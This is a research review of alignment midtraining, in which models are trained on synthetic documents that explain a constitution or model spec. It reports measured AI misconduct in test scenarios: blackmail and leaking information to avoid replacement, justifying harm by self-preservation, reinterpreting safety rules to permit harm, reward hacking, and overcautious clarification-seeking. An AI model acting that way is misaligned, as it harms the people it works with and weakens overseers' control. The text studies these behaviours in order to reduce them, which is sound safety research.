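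Their suspicion that such chats can teach a model to make things up fits the training objective. Suppose a user in one of these chats asks the assistant how it ranks safety against helpfulness, and the assistant gives a ranking the model has never seen. The model can get better at predicting this text by learning the ranking, or by learning that assistants answer confidently when they don't know the answer.

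The comparison is weaker evidence about conduct than about knowledge, because each chat was just one question and a reworded article, and a developer who wanted to improve a model's behaviour would write better ones. Google DeepMind researchers did this for Gemini, with chats in which the assistant displays a trait without announcing it. They found that documents taught stated knowledge much more effectively than chats alone, but that the chats brought some improvement on every alignment test, while documents helped on most.

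### A larger mix

After early success with a small set of chats about users' ethical dilemmas, Kutasov and colleagues wanted to teach the constitution more generally. They expected documents to work well because documents can explain the principles behind good conduct as well as the conduct itself, and because they act directly on the model's prior. They also expected documents to give the model a detailed picture of Claude's whole character, so that later training on a few traits would bring out the others. Anthropic had seen a similar effect in an earlier study in which auditors searched for a model's hidden objective.

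The blackmail rate fell further with more data. A varied set of more than 300 million tokens, including some fiction, cut it from over 60% to 25%, and it was still falling at 350 million. A large dataset with more emphasis on positive stories cut the rate from 65% to 19%. The smaller datasets weren't random samples of the larger ones, so the trend also reflects small differences in content, though the team doesn't think this matters much.

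A fall to less than a third of the starting rate is large for text unrelated to the test. The model still blackmails someone in about one run in five. The remaining rate is less alarming given that the experimental models had only a small amount of generic chat training after the documents, and a released model gets much more. The figures measure the effect of the documents alone.

Cho and colleagues provide some confirmation from outside Anthropic. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write documents about 40 values from the company's constitution. The resulting 394 million tokens include some material twice, with and without an added passage of explicit reasoning. They trained the open base model on a mixture of these documents and ordinary pretraining text, and trained a control on the ordinary text alone. The blackmail rate of the models trained on constitution documents was 18.5 percentage points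 lower than the control's right after midtraining, 18.7 points lower after SFT and 17.5 points lower after further training on school maths problems. The models' general ability did not decline.

The same study casts some doubt on one of Anthropic's main claims, that explaining the reasons for good behaviour matters more than just describing it. Neither adding reasoning nor changing the order in which the values were introduced made much lasting difference. Cho and colleagues concluded that including the content matters more than how it is structured, but they warn that their reasoning passages may not have been precise enough to teach anything distinct. They also didn't train a model on the same content through SFT, so they can't say whether midtraining was the better stage for it.

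In other tests, the constitution models had three advantages right after midtraining, all of which disappeared after SFT. They did better when a user pushed back over two turns and when two values conflicted, and their behaviour depended less on whether they were told that someone was monitoring them. Cho and colleagues suggest that the documents set a default, and that resisting pressure within a conversation is harder to learn. The blackmail result doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because that scenario also puts a model under pressure, and the researchers say they are curious why the documents helped there.

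### Stories about a healthy mind

The stories in Anthropic's mix can describe how a character reached a decision and what it was like to make it, whereas a transcript shows what an assistant did. If the Assistant is a character that the model has learned to simulate, as in the persona account, training on these stories is a way to shape the character that produces the behaviour.

Because models learn about characters mostly from writing about people, Kutasov and colleagues based their idea of a good character partly on psychology. They generated about 12,000 stories, some 30 million tokens, in which an AI shows good "mental health" by setting boundaries, handling self-criticism without being overwhelmed, and staying calm in difficult conversations. The narration includes the AI's inner monologue or describes how it deals with its emotions. Many of the stories are about ordinary but awkward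 conversations with users, and they are not specifically about blackmail.

Adding these stories to the existing documents reduced blackmail and other honeypot misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the existing documents alone. It is not clear whether the stories worked because they portrayed psychological health. Kutasov and colleagues believe this was important, but they allow that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked as well. An experiment with an equal quantity of stories about kind AIs, without the psychological content, would help to test this.

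The rewritten novels in *Alignment Pretraining*, which did much worse than targeted documents, differed from Anthropic's stories in length and focus. The 5,219 novels averaged roughly 169,000 tokens each, about 881 million in total, and the AI was often not the main character. Anthropic's 12,000 stories average about 2,500 tokens and focus on the AI and its reasons. This difference fits Tice and colleagues' suggestion that plot and scenery diluted the lesson, but neither team tested this directly.

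### Memorised or internalised

To check whether models would act on the constitution or only recite it, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on different mixes and quantities of constitution documents, followed by a small set of generic chats. They compared each model's scores on factual recall, open-ended questions about values, and blackmail. Models that knew the constitution better also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less. Because the chats were generic, this improvement presumably came from the documents. The researchers concluded that the models had "somewhat" internalised the text and were not simply memorising it.

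The correlation rules out the worst case, in which a model gains perfect recall and blackmails as much as before. It doesn't show that knowing the constitution improved behaviour, because the models differed in how many documents they had trained on, and more documents could raise recall and reduce blackmail through separate mechanisms.

Other evidence suggests that a model's knowledge can improve without its behaviour improving. The Google DeepMind researchers asked their Gemini models to name three important values, among other questions, and scored how well the answers matched the traits they had tried to teach. Their early midtrained models did better on these questions but didn't reliably show the traits in conversation. Good behaviour came only after further work on the data. Anthropic also has an unexplained result in which RL improved its models' factual recall but not their open-ended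 scores.

A harder test is whether a belief learned from documents affects what a model learns later. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3, an open 70-billion-parameter chat model, on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably and kept doing so under hostile questioning. The researchers then used RL to teach it to reward hack, which can make a model misbehave much more broadly. They hoped that seeing hacking as acceptable would protect the model from this. Instead, it ended up more misaligned than models that had learned to hack without the documents, with all its runs scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

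Jose and Stastny think that documents can create a new association but struggle to override one that the model already has, such as the link between cheating and being bad. Their documents presented as acceptable something that the rest of the model's training text treats as wrong, whereas people already admire most of the conduct that the constitution prescribes, so Anthropic's task may be easier. But the experiment shows that a model can pass many tests of belief and still learn the wrong lesson afterwards, and Kutasov and colleagues did not test for this. An October 2025 study from Anthropic, *Believe It or Not*, likewise found that document training only sometimes makes a model believe what it has been taught.

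A model's reports of Claude's beliefs differ from its reports of its own, which is another sign that the lesson is incomplete. Kutasov and colleagues could not close this gap by adding chats in which the assistant gives excellent, constitution-aligned answers, and they say eliminating it may be an important area for future research.

The documents may be part of the reason. In the rewriting step, Anthropic tells Claude to write as a third party discussing Claude, except in quotations and sample conversations. A model trained on hundreds of millions of tokens of this learns a lot about someone called Claude, but must then learn from a small set of chats that it is Claude. The first-person comments that Minder and colleagues inserted in their pretraining text don't require the model to make this connection. Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of the two approaches, so this is only a guess.

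### Whether the effect survives RL

These gains would be of little use if they disappeared in later RL. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model that differed in their training data before RL.

| Version | Constitution documents | Chat-format training |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | Generic chats and agentic tasks, mainly ordinary uses such as maths and coding, with a little safety data |
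| Documents | Yes | The same generic data |
| Documents and harmlessness | Yes | High-quality examples that focus on harmlessness |
| Documents and values | Yes | High-quality answers to questions about the model's values and beliefs |

Kutasov and colleagues trained all four versions with RL on tasks that target harmlessness. During training they measured agentic misalignment and knowledge of the constitution, and ran a light version of their automated audit. They report that the versions that started out more aligned remained so throughout, both in avoiding bad behaviour and in showing admirable behaviour. In their longer account they also claim that document training interacts positively with RL and gives a qualitatively better model at the end.

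The comparison between the baseline and the documents version is the cleanest, because only the documents differ. The other two versions had both documents and better chats, and no version had better chats alone, so their results can't show how much of the advantage came from each.

Kutasov and colleagues chose harmlessness tasks because they thought these were the most likely to reduce misalignment. This gave the baseline its best chance of catching up, but it didn't. The documents therefore seem to add something that this kind of RL does not provide alone. However, the experiment is a fairly mild test of whether the documents' effect lasts, because RL for harmlessness pushes the model in the same direction as the constitution.

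In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026; Roger works at Anthropic) tested RL that pushes against constitution training. They first taught gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's open models, a constitution of five rules, using documents, then example answers, then RL with a judge that rewarded following the rules. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, and the models with constitution training did so for 60%. After 120 steps there was almost no difference. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm became harmful about as slowly, so the temporary protection didn't come from that rule.

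Their constitution was also less effective than Anthropic's at reducing agentic misalignment. Before any hostile RL, two of the three versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third about as often. The constitution included preferences for certain cheeses and for American companies, which the researchers used to measure how well the model had learned it, so it wasn't meant as careful moral training. Still, the result suggests that training on documents about a constitution doesn't automatically reduce this kind of misconduct, and that their content or quality matters.

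None of this contradicts Anthropic's stated position. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods can't replace good RL, and that they don't believe the methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to reward hack in tasks that encourage it. The developer also has to make sure the rewards are consistent with the constitution.

Most of Anthropic's experiments used Haiku- and Sonnet-class models. It has applied the techniques to its released models since Claude Opus 4.5, but says it has no systematic evidence about how their effects change as models grow. Its tests cover three honeypots and a broader but finite audit.

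They also warn that another lab might get different results, because undocumented details may matter. The Google DeepMind researchers borrowed heavily from Anthropic's published pipeline and still spent many weeks without a positive result from midtraining. Their models often became much less capable. They think one helpful change was starting from a pretrained checkpoint, as Anthropic does. When they started from a post-trained model, the documents seemed to erase some of its basic chat skills. It sometimes lost the ability to call tools, which could look like a principled refusal to use them on a safety test.

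## Documents that explain a model specification

Kutasov and colleagues mostly measured how documents alone change a model's behaviour. Documents may also change what a model learns from later example conversations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) test this in *Model Spec Midtraining* (MSM), where they train a model on documents that explain a specification before training it on the example conversations.

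Li and Wichers did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which outside researchers carry out safety projects under the supervision of Anthropic staff. The MSM experiments used Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models, with specifications that the team wrote for the purpose, so they do not show how Anthropic trains Claude. Jonathan Kutasov, one of the supervisors, also led separate research on Claude that Anthropic published three days later.

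### When examples fit more than one lesson

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example about cheese. A developer wants a model to value affordability, meaning that it prefers cheap, widely available things to expensive, scarce ones, but the only data is a set of chats in which the assistant states cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. An assistant that values affordability would give these answers, but so would one that favours American culture or just likes cream cheese. A model can therefore imitate the chats perfectly and still have learned the wrong value.

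It helps to think of training as a choice between explanations, though a neural network doesn't literally calculate one. Call the affordability explanation A and the American one B. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | chats) / P(B | chats) = [P(chats | A) / P(chats | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

If A and B predict the chats equally well, the term in the first brackets is 1, and the chats leave the odds between A and B unchanged. More chats of the same kind won't change them either. The developer can add examples on which A and B make different predictions, or change the odds before the model sees any chats, as MSM tries to do.

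The same ambiguity arises with safety. In ordinary chats, an assistant that would accept being replaced gives the same answers as one that would resist, because nobody is threatening to replace it. A developer could add training examples in which someone threatens to, but can't foresee every situation that matters.

### From the specification to the training text

In MSM, the developer writes the specification, then has a language model write documents that discuss it from many angles. The formats include internal memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies, according to The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. The developer trains its model on these documents, then fine-tunes it on conversations in which the assistant follows the specification. Li and colleagues expect the documents to teach the principles and the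 reasons for them, and the conversations to teach the model to act on them.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built their own pipeline on the same practices and published its prompts. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages under a written charter. They crossed 36 subject areas with 68 types of document, from logbooks to job descriptions, for 2,448 combinations, and assigned each planned document one part of the charter to cover. One planned document was an incident report reconstructing how a clerk had checked a crew's skill rating before a bad assignment. They prompted the writing model to show the clerk's purpose through the clerk's reasoning and what is at stake, not only by stating it.

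Each draft then went through a critique and a rewrite, as in Anthropic's process. Another model judged whether the result stated the rule correctly without inventing others. About a fifth of the 117,501 documents in the main batch failed this review or another automatic check.

Li and colleagues also found that the documents have to connect the behaviour to the value explicitly. The Decoder reports that having both appear together in the training data wasn't enough. In the cheese case, a document that separately mentions an assistant's taste for cream cheese and its concern for affordability would leave the connection unstated. The document should present the taste as a result of the concern, for instance by having the assistant recommend cream cheese because most people can afford it.

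### Two models and the same cheese chats

To test the cheese case, Li and colleagues wrote two specifications with the same cheese preferences. One justified the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, each on documents about one specification, then fine-tuned both on the same chats about cheese.

The models then differed on subjects the chats never covered. The model trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper and more accessible items in art, transport and fashion. The model trained on the American documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The team repeated the training four times with different random seeds.

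The documents alone could explain this, since training on many documents that praise American things may make a model more pro-American even without the cheese chats. Li and colleagues tested this possibility by training models on the documents and general instruction data but not the chats. These models showed the intended value less strongly, so the chats contributed something.

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and proposed a stricter test. If T is how often a model shows the trait, they calculated

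T(documents and chats) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

Suppose a model takes the pro-American side 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 45% with only the chats and 50% with only the documents. If the effects add up, both together should give 55%. If the model instead reaches 70%, the formula gives 70 − 45 − 50 + 40 = 15 extra points, which suggests that the documents changed what the model learned from the chats.

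Their results, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 | +16.0 |
| Gemma | +11.5 | +4.3 |
| OLMo | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| Qwen | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | +19.9 | +1.0 |
| Granite | +8.4 | +6.2 |

Six of the twelve figures are clearly above zero, one is marginal, and the other five are indistinguishable from zero. Llama, the family that Li and colleagues used, had the largest effect for American values and none for affordability. In OLMo, Qwen and Mistral Nemo, the models trained on the American documents were more pro-American without the cheese chats than with them. Baines and colleagues conclude that the effect is small and inconsistent at this scale.

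Their version was only approximate, because they didn't have all of the original data and scoring code, trained each model once, and had each model always give its most probable answer. Even so, the effect seems to depend a good deal on the model and the value. The cheese experiment shows that documents can determine which of two readings a model learns from the same examples, but a developer would need to check that this works on a new model before relying on it.

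### The shutdown scenarios

The cheese experiment was a toy example. For their main experiment, Li and colleagues used the agentic misalignment tests. These include the blackmail scenario and others in which a model can leak company information or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced.

They wrote a specification about self-preservation and protecting one's own goals. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement, and why an AI with a limited view of its situation should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

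The fine-tuning data consisted of conversations with one question and one answer, about 10,000 of them in the version where the assistant also writes out its reasoning. These look very little like the test, in which the model uses software tools to work through a long series of emails, finds the opportunity to misbehave without anyone pointing it out, and has to accept its own replacement if it behaves well.

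The main baseline was fine-tuning on the conversations with reasoning and no documents. It copies the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The share of runs with harmful behaviour, averaged over the tests, was:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 68% | 54% |
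| Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 5% | 7% |

The improvement on Qwen2.5 is very large. On Qwen3, most of the improvement came from the conversations, and the documents added a little. When Baines and colleagues ran the released models through the same tests, they came within four points of all six figures, but they measured 10.7% for the Qwen3 model trained on documents, against 14% for the baseline, a gap of only about three points. The Decoder describes the baseline as OpenAI's method, but the baseline leaves out the RL stage of deliberative alignment, so these figures don't show how the full method would compare.

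The documents also let models reach a similar misalignment rate with fewer fine-tuning conversations. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 conversations. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed around 40 times fewer conversations. Qwen3 needed 60 times fewer when the conversations had no written reasoning, and 10 times fewer when they did.

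These reductions in training data don't count the documents, which a lab also has to generate and train on. If we assume an average of 500 tokens per conversation, 80,000 conversations contain 40 million tokens, about as many as the documents. The advantage of adding documents also shrank as the number of conversations grew. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 got close to zero misalignment without any documents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that MSM may add little to very large amounts of reasoning training, though the test was too easy at that point to show a difference.

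MSM might also let a developer improve a model's conduct without training its written reasoning, an advantage that may matter more to a lab. On both models, training on documents and then on conversations without reasoning worked better than training only on conversations with reasoning. Developers want to read a model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and that reasoning is better evidence if nobody has trained the model to write reasoning that developers approve of.

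The models' reasoning changed when they were trained on the documents. According to The Decoder, models without this training often justified harmful actions by the need to survive or by urgency, or played down the consequences. Models trained on the documents tended to accept their impermanence, notice their own bias towards self-preservation and defer to human oversight. The specification seems to have caused this change, but it also closely matched the test. Although the conversations were very different from the test in form, the documents dealt with exactly the temptation that the test presents.

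Anthropic's stories about admirable AIs were a harder trial in this respect because they weren't aimed at the temptations in the tests. The MSM result is good evidence that developers can write documents to counter a failure they already know to worry about. It is much weaker evidence that a general specification would prevent a failure nobody had thought of.

The experiments also started from different kinds of model. MSM is meant for base models, which the cheese experiment used. For the shutdown scenarios, the team used the documents to train models that had already been through post-training, to find out whether the method would help finished models. That order might matter, because a model that already has an identity could learn from the documents what its developers want to see, rather than what it is like.

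Starting from a finished model can also produce one that looks safer only because it has lost some of its ability to use tools, as Google DeepMind's researchers found with Gemini. The MSM recipe included about 10,000 general instruction examples, which probably limits this problem.

The largest models in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, and the team studied only one kind of misalignment. They didn't follow the fine-tuning with RL, which commercial labs normally use heavily. Later studies have tried conflicting examples and RL, with mixed results.

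### Whether a rule needs a reason

Li and colleagues also used MSM to compare ways of writing a specification, work they call "Model Spec science". OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules, while Claude's constitution relies more on explaining values and cultivating judgement. Advocates of explanation argue that a model which understands why a rule exists can work out what to do when no rule applies, while others argue that values are vague and that a long list of specific rules covers more situations and leaves less to interpretation. Labs have mostly chosen between these approaches by philosophical argument.

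The team wrote three specifications around the same five rules. The first contained only the rules. The second added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third, which was about as long as the second, added many detailed subrules instead. The team trained Qwen models on the same number of tokens for each specification, then fine-tuned them.

Both longer specifications led to less misalignment than the bare rules. They differed most clearly in what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify harm. For example, a model might describe its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule is meant to prevent. With the bare rules, the rate of policy misuse was 20% on Qwen2.5 and 6% on Qwen3. The specification with subrules reduced it to 12% and 2%, and the one that explained values reduced it to 2% and 0%.

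Giving reasons helped, but so did adding detail without reasons. The Decoder reports that concrete guidance worked better than broad principles such as "behave like an ethical human". That instruction probably gives a model little guidance, since it leaves open what an ethical human would do if a company were about to delete them.

Khursheed and colleagues found less benefit from giving reasons. They wrote their five-rule constitution in three versions. One gave no reasons, one told the model that the rules were binding because its constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from loyalty to America. In that last version, the model avoids helping with serious harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. The choice of version made little difference to misalignment, honesty or ability. When the researchers then rewarded the models for harmful answers,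 the models given each version argued about equally often that the rule against harm didn't apply, a fault much like policy misuse.

This is limited evidence against explaining values, because the researchers trained each version only once, on a single 20-billion-parameter model, and gave the model a poor reason to avoid harm. A model that avoids harm for the sake of America's reputation can easily make an exception when it thinks nobody will hear about it. But the study by Cho and colleagues, which used Anthropic's own constitution, also found little lasting benefit from adding explicit reasoning to the documents. The evidence that explaining values helps is suggestive at best and comes mainly from the MSM experiments.

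### How to word a value, and which values go together

The wording may matter as well. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make models cautious about money and other resources, on the theory that a misaligned but cautious AI would accept a modest payment to cooperate rather than gamble on rebellion. They set the target level of caution with the utility function u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), where x is in dollars. Under this function, a coin flip between $100 and nothing is worth about $38, so the agent should take a sure $39 over the flip, but not a sure $37.

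The researchers wrote twelve versions of a constitution with this aim. They trained each model to imitate a copy of itself that had the constitution in its prompt, so they did not train on documents. Statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than procedures beginning "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". Making the text more concrete by adding worked examples of gambles usually made the results worse. The amount of training and the choice of model mattered more than most details of the text.

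Training a model on one value in a specification can also change its adherence to others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) responded to the call for Model Spec science by measuring these side effects in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They drew 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and fine-tuned four open base models on 49 of them, one value at a time, using example answers or pairs of better and worse answers. They then tested each model on scenarios in which two values conflicted.

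If a model sided with a value in a share a of the scenarios before training and a larger share a′ afterwards, its score for that value was (a′ − a)/(1 − a), the fraction of the possible increase that training achieved. A rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.5. If the share fell, the score was the change divided by a.

The researchers tried to predict these scores before training. Comparing the values' written descriptions was almost useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05 between similarity of description and the measured effect (1 would be perfect agreement in ranking). They did better by comparing the model's internal activity when its answers follow a value with its activity when its answers oppose that value. The best such method reached 0.45, against a ceiling of about 0.89 for any method of this kind. An author reading a draft specification is therefore unlikely to see which of its values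 will reinforce each other in training.

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values. They inserted a reply that violated those values into the conversation as if the model had written it, and checked whether the model returned to its values in the next turn. Models were more likely to do so if the six values produced similar internal activity in the model (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions again predicted very little. A lab could use a measure like this to compare drafts of a specification before training on them, though with a correlation of 0.43, many of the predictions would be wrong.

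## Whether midtraining effects last and spread

Anthropic's RL experiment rewarded harmlessness, and Li and colleagues stopped before RL. A released model goes through a lot of later training on subjects such as coding and mathematics, and is then used in situations that no midtraining document covered. Midtraining is only useful to a lab if its effects last through that training and spread to those situations. Four groups published tests of this in 2026, with conflicting results.

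### Good and bad examples at OpenAI

OpenAI trained two copies of its o4-mini-sized base model on the dilemma documents from *Alignment Pretraining*. One copy got 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which the AI chooses well, and the other got the same number in which it chooses badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received no safety training, only the same reasoning training, which was SFT followed by RL on mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks whose answers a program could check. Afterwards they scored about equally on hard science questions and programming contest problems, so the documents hadn't damaged their general ability.

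As expected, the model trained on good examples did best on the multiple-choice dilemmas from the original study, followed by the one with no documents and then the one trained on bad examples. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and all three models scored much higher. The gaps shrank further on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents. OpenAI writes in its summary that the effects tend to disappear during reasoning training. That seems a little strong for this test, since OpenAI reports a clear difference between the models in the results section.

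The chat tests were less like the documents. OpenAI checked how often the models followed its Model Spec, whether they deceived users in conversations taken from real ChatGPT traffic, how they handled hard trade-offs in fields such as health and law, and whether they showed emergent misalignment. It also ran the blackmail scenario, the test of removing safety checks, and 150 questions about the model's own goals. Models trained on good examples and models trained on bad ones did about equally well on five of these seven tests. Those trained on good examples behaved better on blackmail, while those trained on bad examples did better on the hard trade-offs.

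Both of these models scored at least as well as the one without documents on every chat test, and substantially better on blackmail and the trade-offs. So even documents about misbehaving AIs made the model less likely to blackmail someone. Similarly, in *Alignment Pretraining*, the model given misaligned examples throughout behaved better after post-training than the unmodified one.

OpenAI's researchers say they have no good explanation. They hypothesize that either kind of document makes alignment failures more salient to the model, so it needs fewer examples to learn good conduct in RL. They didn't train a fourth copy on 340 million tokens of unrelated text, so some of the shared gain may have nothing to do with alignment. The RL also had a larger effect than the documents. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during RL, even though the RL rewarded only correct answers.

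The agentic tests showed no consistent pattern. Some gave the model a chance to break rules secretly or underperform on purpose. Others set impossible coding problems, such as writing a program that must run faster than is possible, which a model could pass only by cheating. The model trained on good examples did best on a test of collusion between agents and on one about falsifying logs, but worst on one about verifying a long document. Averaged over the agentic tests, the three models did about equally well.

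OpenAI presented these as early negative results, but they can be read more hopefully. The effect on questions resembling the documents lasted through a full course of reasoning RL, with no loss of ability. Colluding and falsifying logs are also close to the documents' subject. The documents came from a study of a fairly narrow hypothesis, so a lab that wanted a well-behaved agent would probably write different ones.

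This reading doesn't explain why the bad examples helped about as much as the good ones. If the documents worked by giving the model a character, the bad examples should have given it a bad one. OpenAI's result fits better with the idea that the documents taught the model what the dilemmas are about, and that later training determined how it responded.

### Gemini and the traits document

Researchers at Google DeepMind had more success by combining documents with chats. They began with a short list of traits they wanted Gemini 3 Flash to have. They used the list to generate documents, such as Reddit threads, emails and research papers, set in a world where Gemini already has those traits. They also generated chats in which the assistant shows the same traits.

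For each chat, the researchers had a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, invent a situation in which one trait matters and turn it into a user's request. They checked how a model would answer by default, and if the answer was full of platitudes, they could change the request to demand closer attention to detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered with the trait in its instructions and revised the answer in a separate conversation. An automatic rater removed unrealistic chats. The researchers deleted the instructions before training, so the model had to learn to show the trait unprompted.

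The chats were single exchanges in which somebody asks for difficult advice. The team chose four tests that each differ from this in at least one way. In the first, Gemini plays a therapist, and another model plays a deluded client who tries over many turns to have the delusions confirmed. In the second, Gemini uses software tools and has a strong incentive to break a constraint to meet a target. The third is a set of agentic misalignment scenarios. The fourth is an audit in which another model spends five turns trying to provoke a violation of one trait, changing its approach as it goes.

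The chats helped on all four tests. The documents helped on most of them, often adding to the effect of the chats, and general ability hardly changed. This is encouraging because the tests were very different from the training data and the model is a commercial one. But the team used the audit to tune its method, so the audit scores are weaker evidence than the others. Training also ended with SFT or, in some runs, a form of preference training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains would survive RL.

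Some of the lessons spread too far. The team tried to teach "appropriate agency" with chats in which the assistant asks for clarification when a request is vague. Each chat was reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" According to the researchers, this happens because a model that sees thousands of examples of "if X, then Y" can reduce its loss by always doing Y when none of the examples lack X. They suspect their first documents failed for the same reason, since a bare list of traits forces a trait into every conversation. The version that worked best also explained how to weigh traits against each other and when not to follow them, though the team didn't test the effect of those explanations separately.

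A habit can also spread without affecting the test scores. Many of the chats opened by validating the user's feelings, and the researchers thought this might encourage the model to agree with deluded clients. They removed those chats and retrained the model. The share of its replies that opened with validation fell from 26% to 20%, but its score on the delusion test barely changed.

### Later examples that contradict the documents

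In the experiments at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, later training never directly contradicted the documents. Baines and colleagues tested what happens when it does, using their invented world of trading voyages. The charter's rules for how the AI clerk chooses a crew cover skill, workload and fairness, but not price. A profit-seeking clerk would instead pick the cheapest crew.

The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, on documents about either clerks who follow the charter or clerks who maximise profit. Each set had 47.5 million tokens, and training went through it four times, for 190 million in total. A control copy was trained only on ordinary pretraining text. All the copies then received general chat training, followed by training on 8,192 example assignments.

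In the basic version, the crew the charter favoured was also the cheapest in every example, so the examples fitted either motive. The researchers then tested the models on cases where the two motives led to different crews. The model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, compared with 37% for the control. The model trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The effect was much clearer than in their repeat of the cheese experiment. It also held on smaller models, except the smallest, with 4 billion parameters, which didn't respond to the documents at all.

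The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases in which the charter and profit conflicted and the assistant chose the cheapest crew. The table shows the share of conflicting cases in which each model followed the charter.

| Charter documents seen | Neutral examples only | 2% of examples favour profit |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 37% | 5% |
| 190 million tokens | 90% | 13% |
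| 1 billion tokens | 89% | 17% |

The reverse experiment, with profit documents and 164 examples that favoured the charter, reduced profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%. The model still chose profit slightly more often than it followed the charter (38%), although Baines and colleagues describe both results as reversals.

The odds formula from the cheese experiment would lead us to expect that 164 short examples can undo the effect of a billion tokens. The neutral examples don't change the odds. Suppose that a clerk who follows the charter would pick the cheapest crew by mistake in one conflict out of ten. Each of the 164 examples then multiplies the odds in favour of profit by about ten, and together they outweigh any prior that documents could plausibly create. These were also the only examples that showed the model what to do in a conflict, and every test case was a conflict.

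The result shows that documents can set a default, but direct demonstrations in the same kind of situation easily override it. This matters because labs can't check every example or graded task in post-training. A small number that reward a shortcut could have the same effect as the 164, at least in situations like the ones where the shortcut worked.

A lab might also miss this effect if it only asked the model questions. The model that had seen contradictory examples and the model that hadn't gave nearly the same answers to a quiz on the charter, to questions about how they would pick a crew, and to general questions about following rules when breaking them would be cheaper. They endorsed the charter about equally often and differed only in the assignments they made. Reminding a smaller model to follow the charter by name made no significant difference, but giving it the full text of the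 rules did.

The documents gave more protection when the test was unlike the contradictory examples. Baines and colleagues repeated the shutdown experiment from *Model Spec Midtraining*, but replaced some of the good conversations with answers Claude had written to contradict the specification. With no bad answers, Qwen2.5 misbehaved in 6% of runs if it had trained on the documents. When 2% of the answers were bad, it misbehaved in 31% of runs with the documents and 65% without them. When 20% were bad, the rate with the documents reached 67%, the same as before any of this training. Qwen3 returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the answers were bad.

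Li and colleagues had run a similar experiment and reported a more robust effect. But in that experiment, the model they trained on documents misbehaved about half the time even with no bad answers in its training data, which doesn't fit their headline result of 5%. Baines and colleagues got close to that 5% with both the released models and their own, so their less favourable curve is probably more reliable.

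### Rules that later examples leave out

A lab hopes a model that learns part of a constitution from examples will learn the rest from documents. Baines and colleagues tested this with the seven rules in the charter that can decide which crew sails. The documents covered all seven, but only five ever decided the crew in the examples. The rule that a crew can't take a fourth run in a week, for instance, never did. All the examples followed the charter this time, even when another crew was cheaper.

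Every model learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the documents. On the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air made the charter's choice 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without. For Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents helped, but neither model followed these two rules reliably enough to be trusted with them.

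The result also depended on what the documents contained. Half of them worked through a particular case. In one memo, four crews are tied on runs this year and days since their last job, so the clerk has to give the voyage to the crew that has deferred most often this quarter. The other half described the practice and its purpose without deciding a case. For the two rules missing from the examples, the researchers then replaced the worked cases with the same number of tokens of description, and the documents helped less in both models.

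They also removed all the worked cases from the documents for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and went back to the neutral examples. The usual documents had raised its rate of following the charter from 22% to 65%, but the documents without worked cases raised it only to 37%. This suggests that much of what midtraining teaches comes from demonstrations inside the documents, in which case it has some of the same limits as SFT. Those limits would matter more for behaviours that nobody can demonstrate than for ones that a writer can at least imagine in detail.

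Their other invented setting was Python 4, a fictional version of the programming language. Its rules include ending each line with two semicolons and writing AND in capitals. They wrote about 50 million tokens of documents covering eight rules, then trained the models on solutions that used only four of them. Before training on these solutions, GLM-4.5-Air used the other four rules in 75% of the tests designed to require them. This fell to 68% after 256 examples and 50% after 1,024. The two smaller models fell further, to 24% and 9%.

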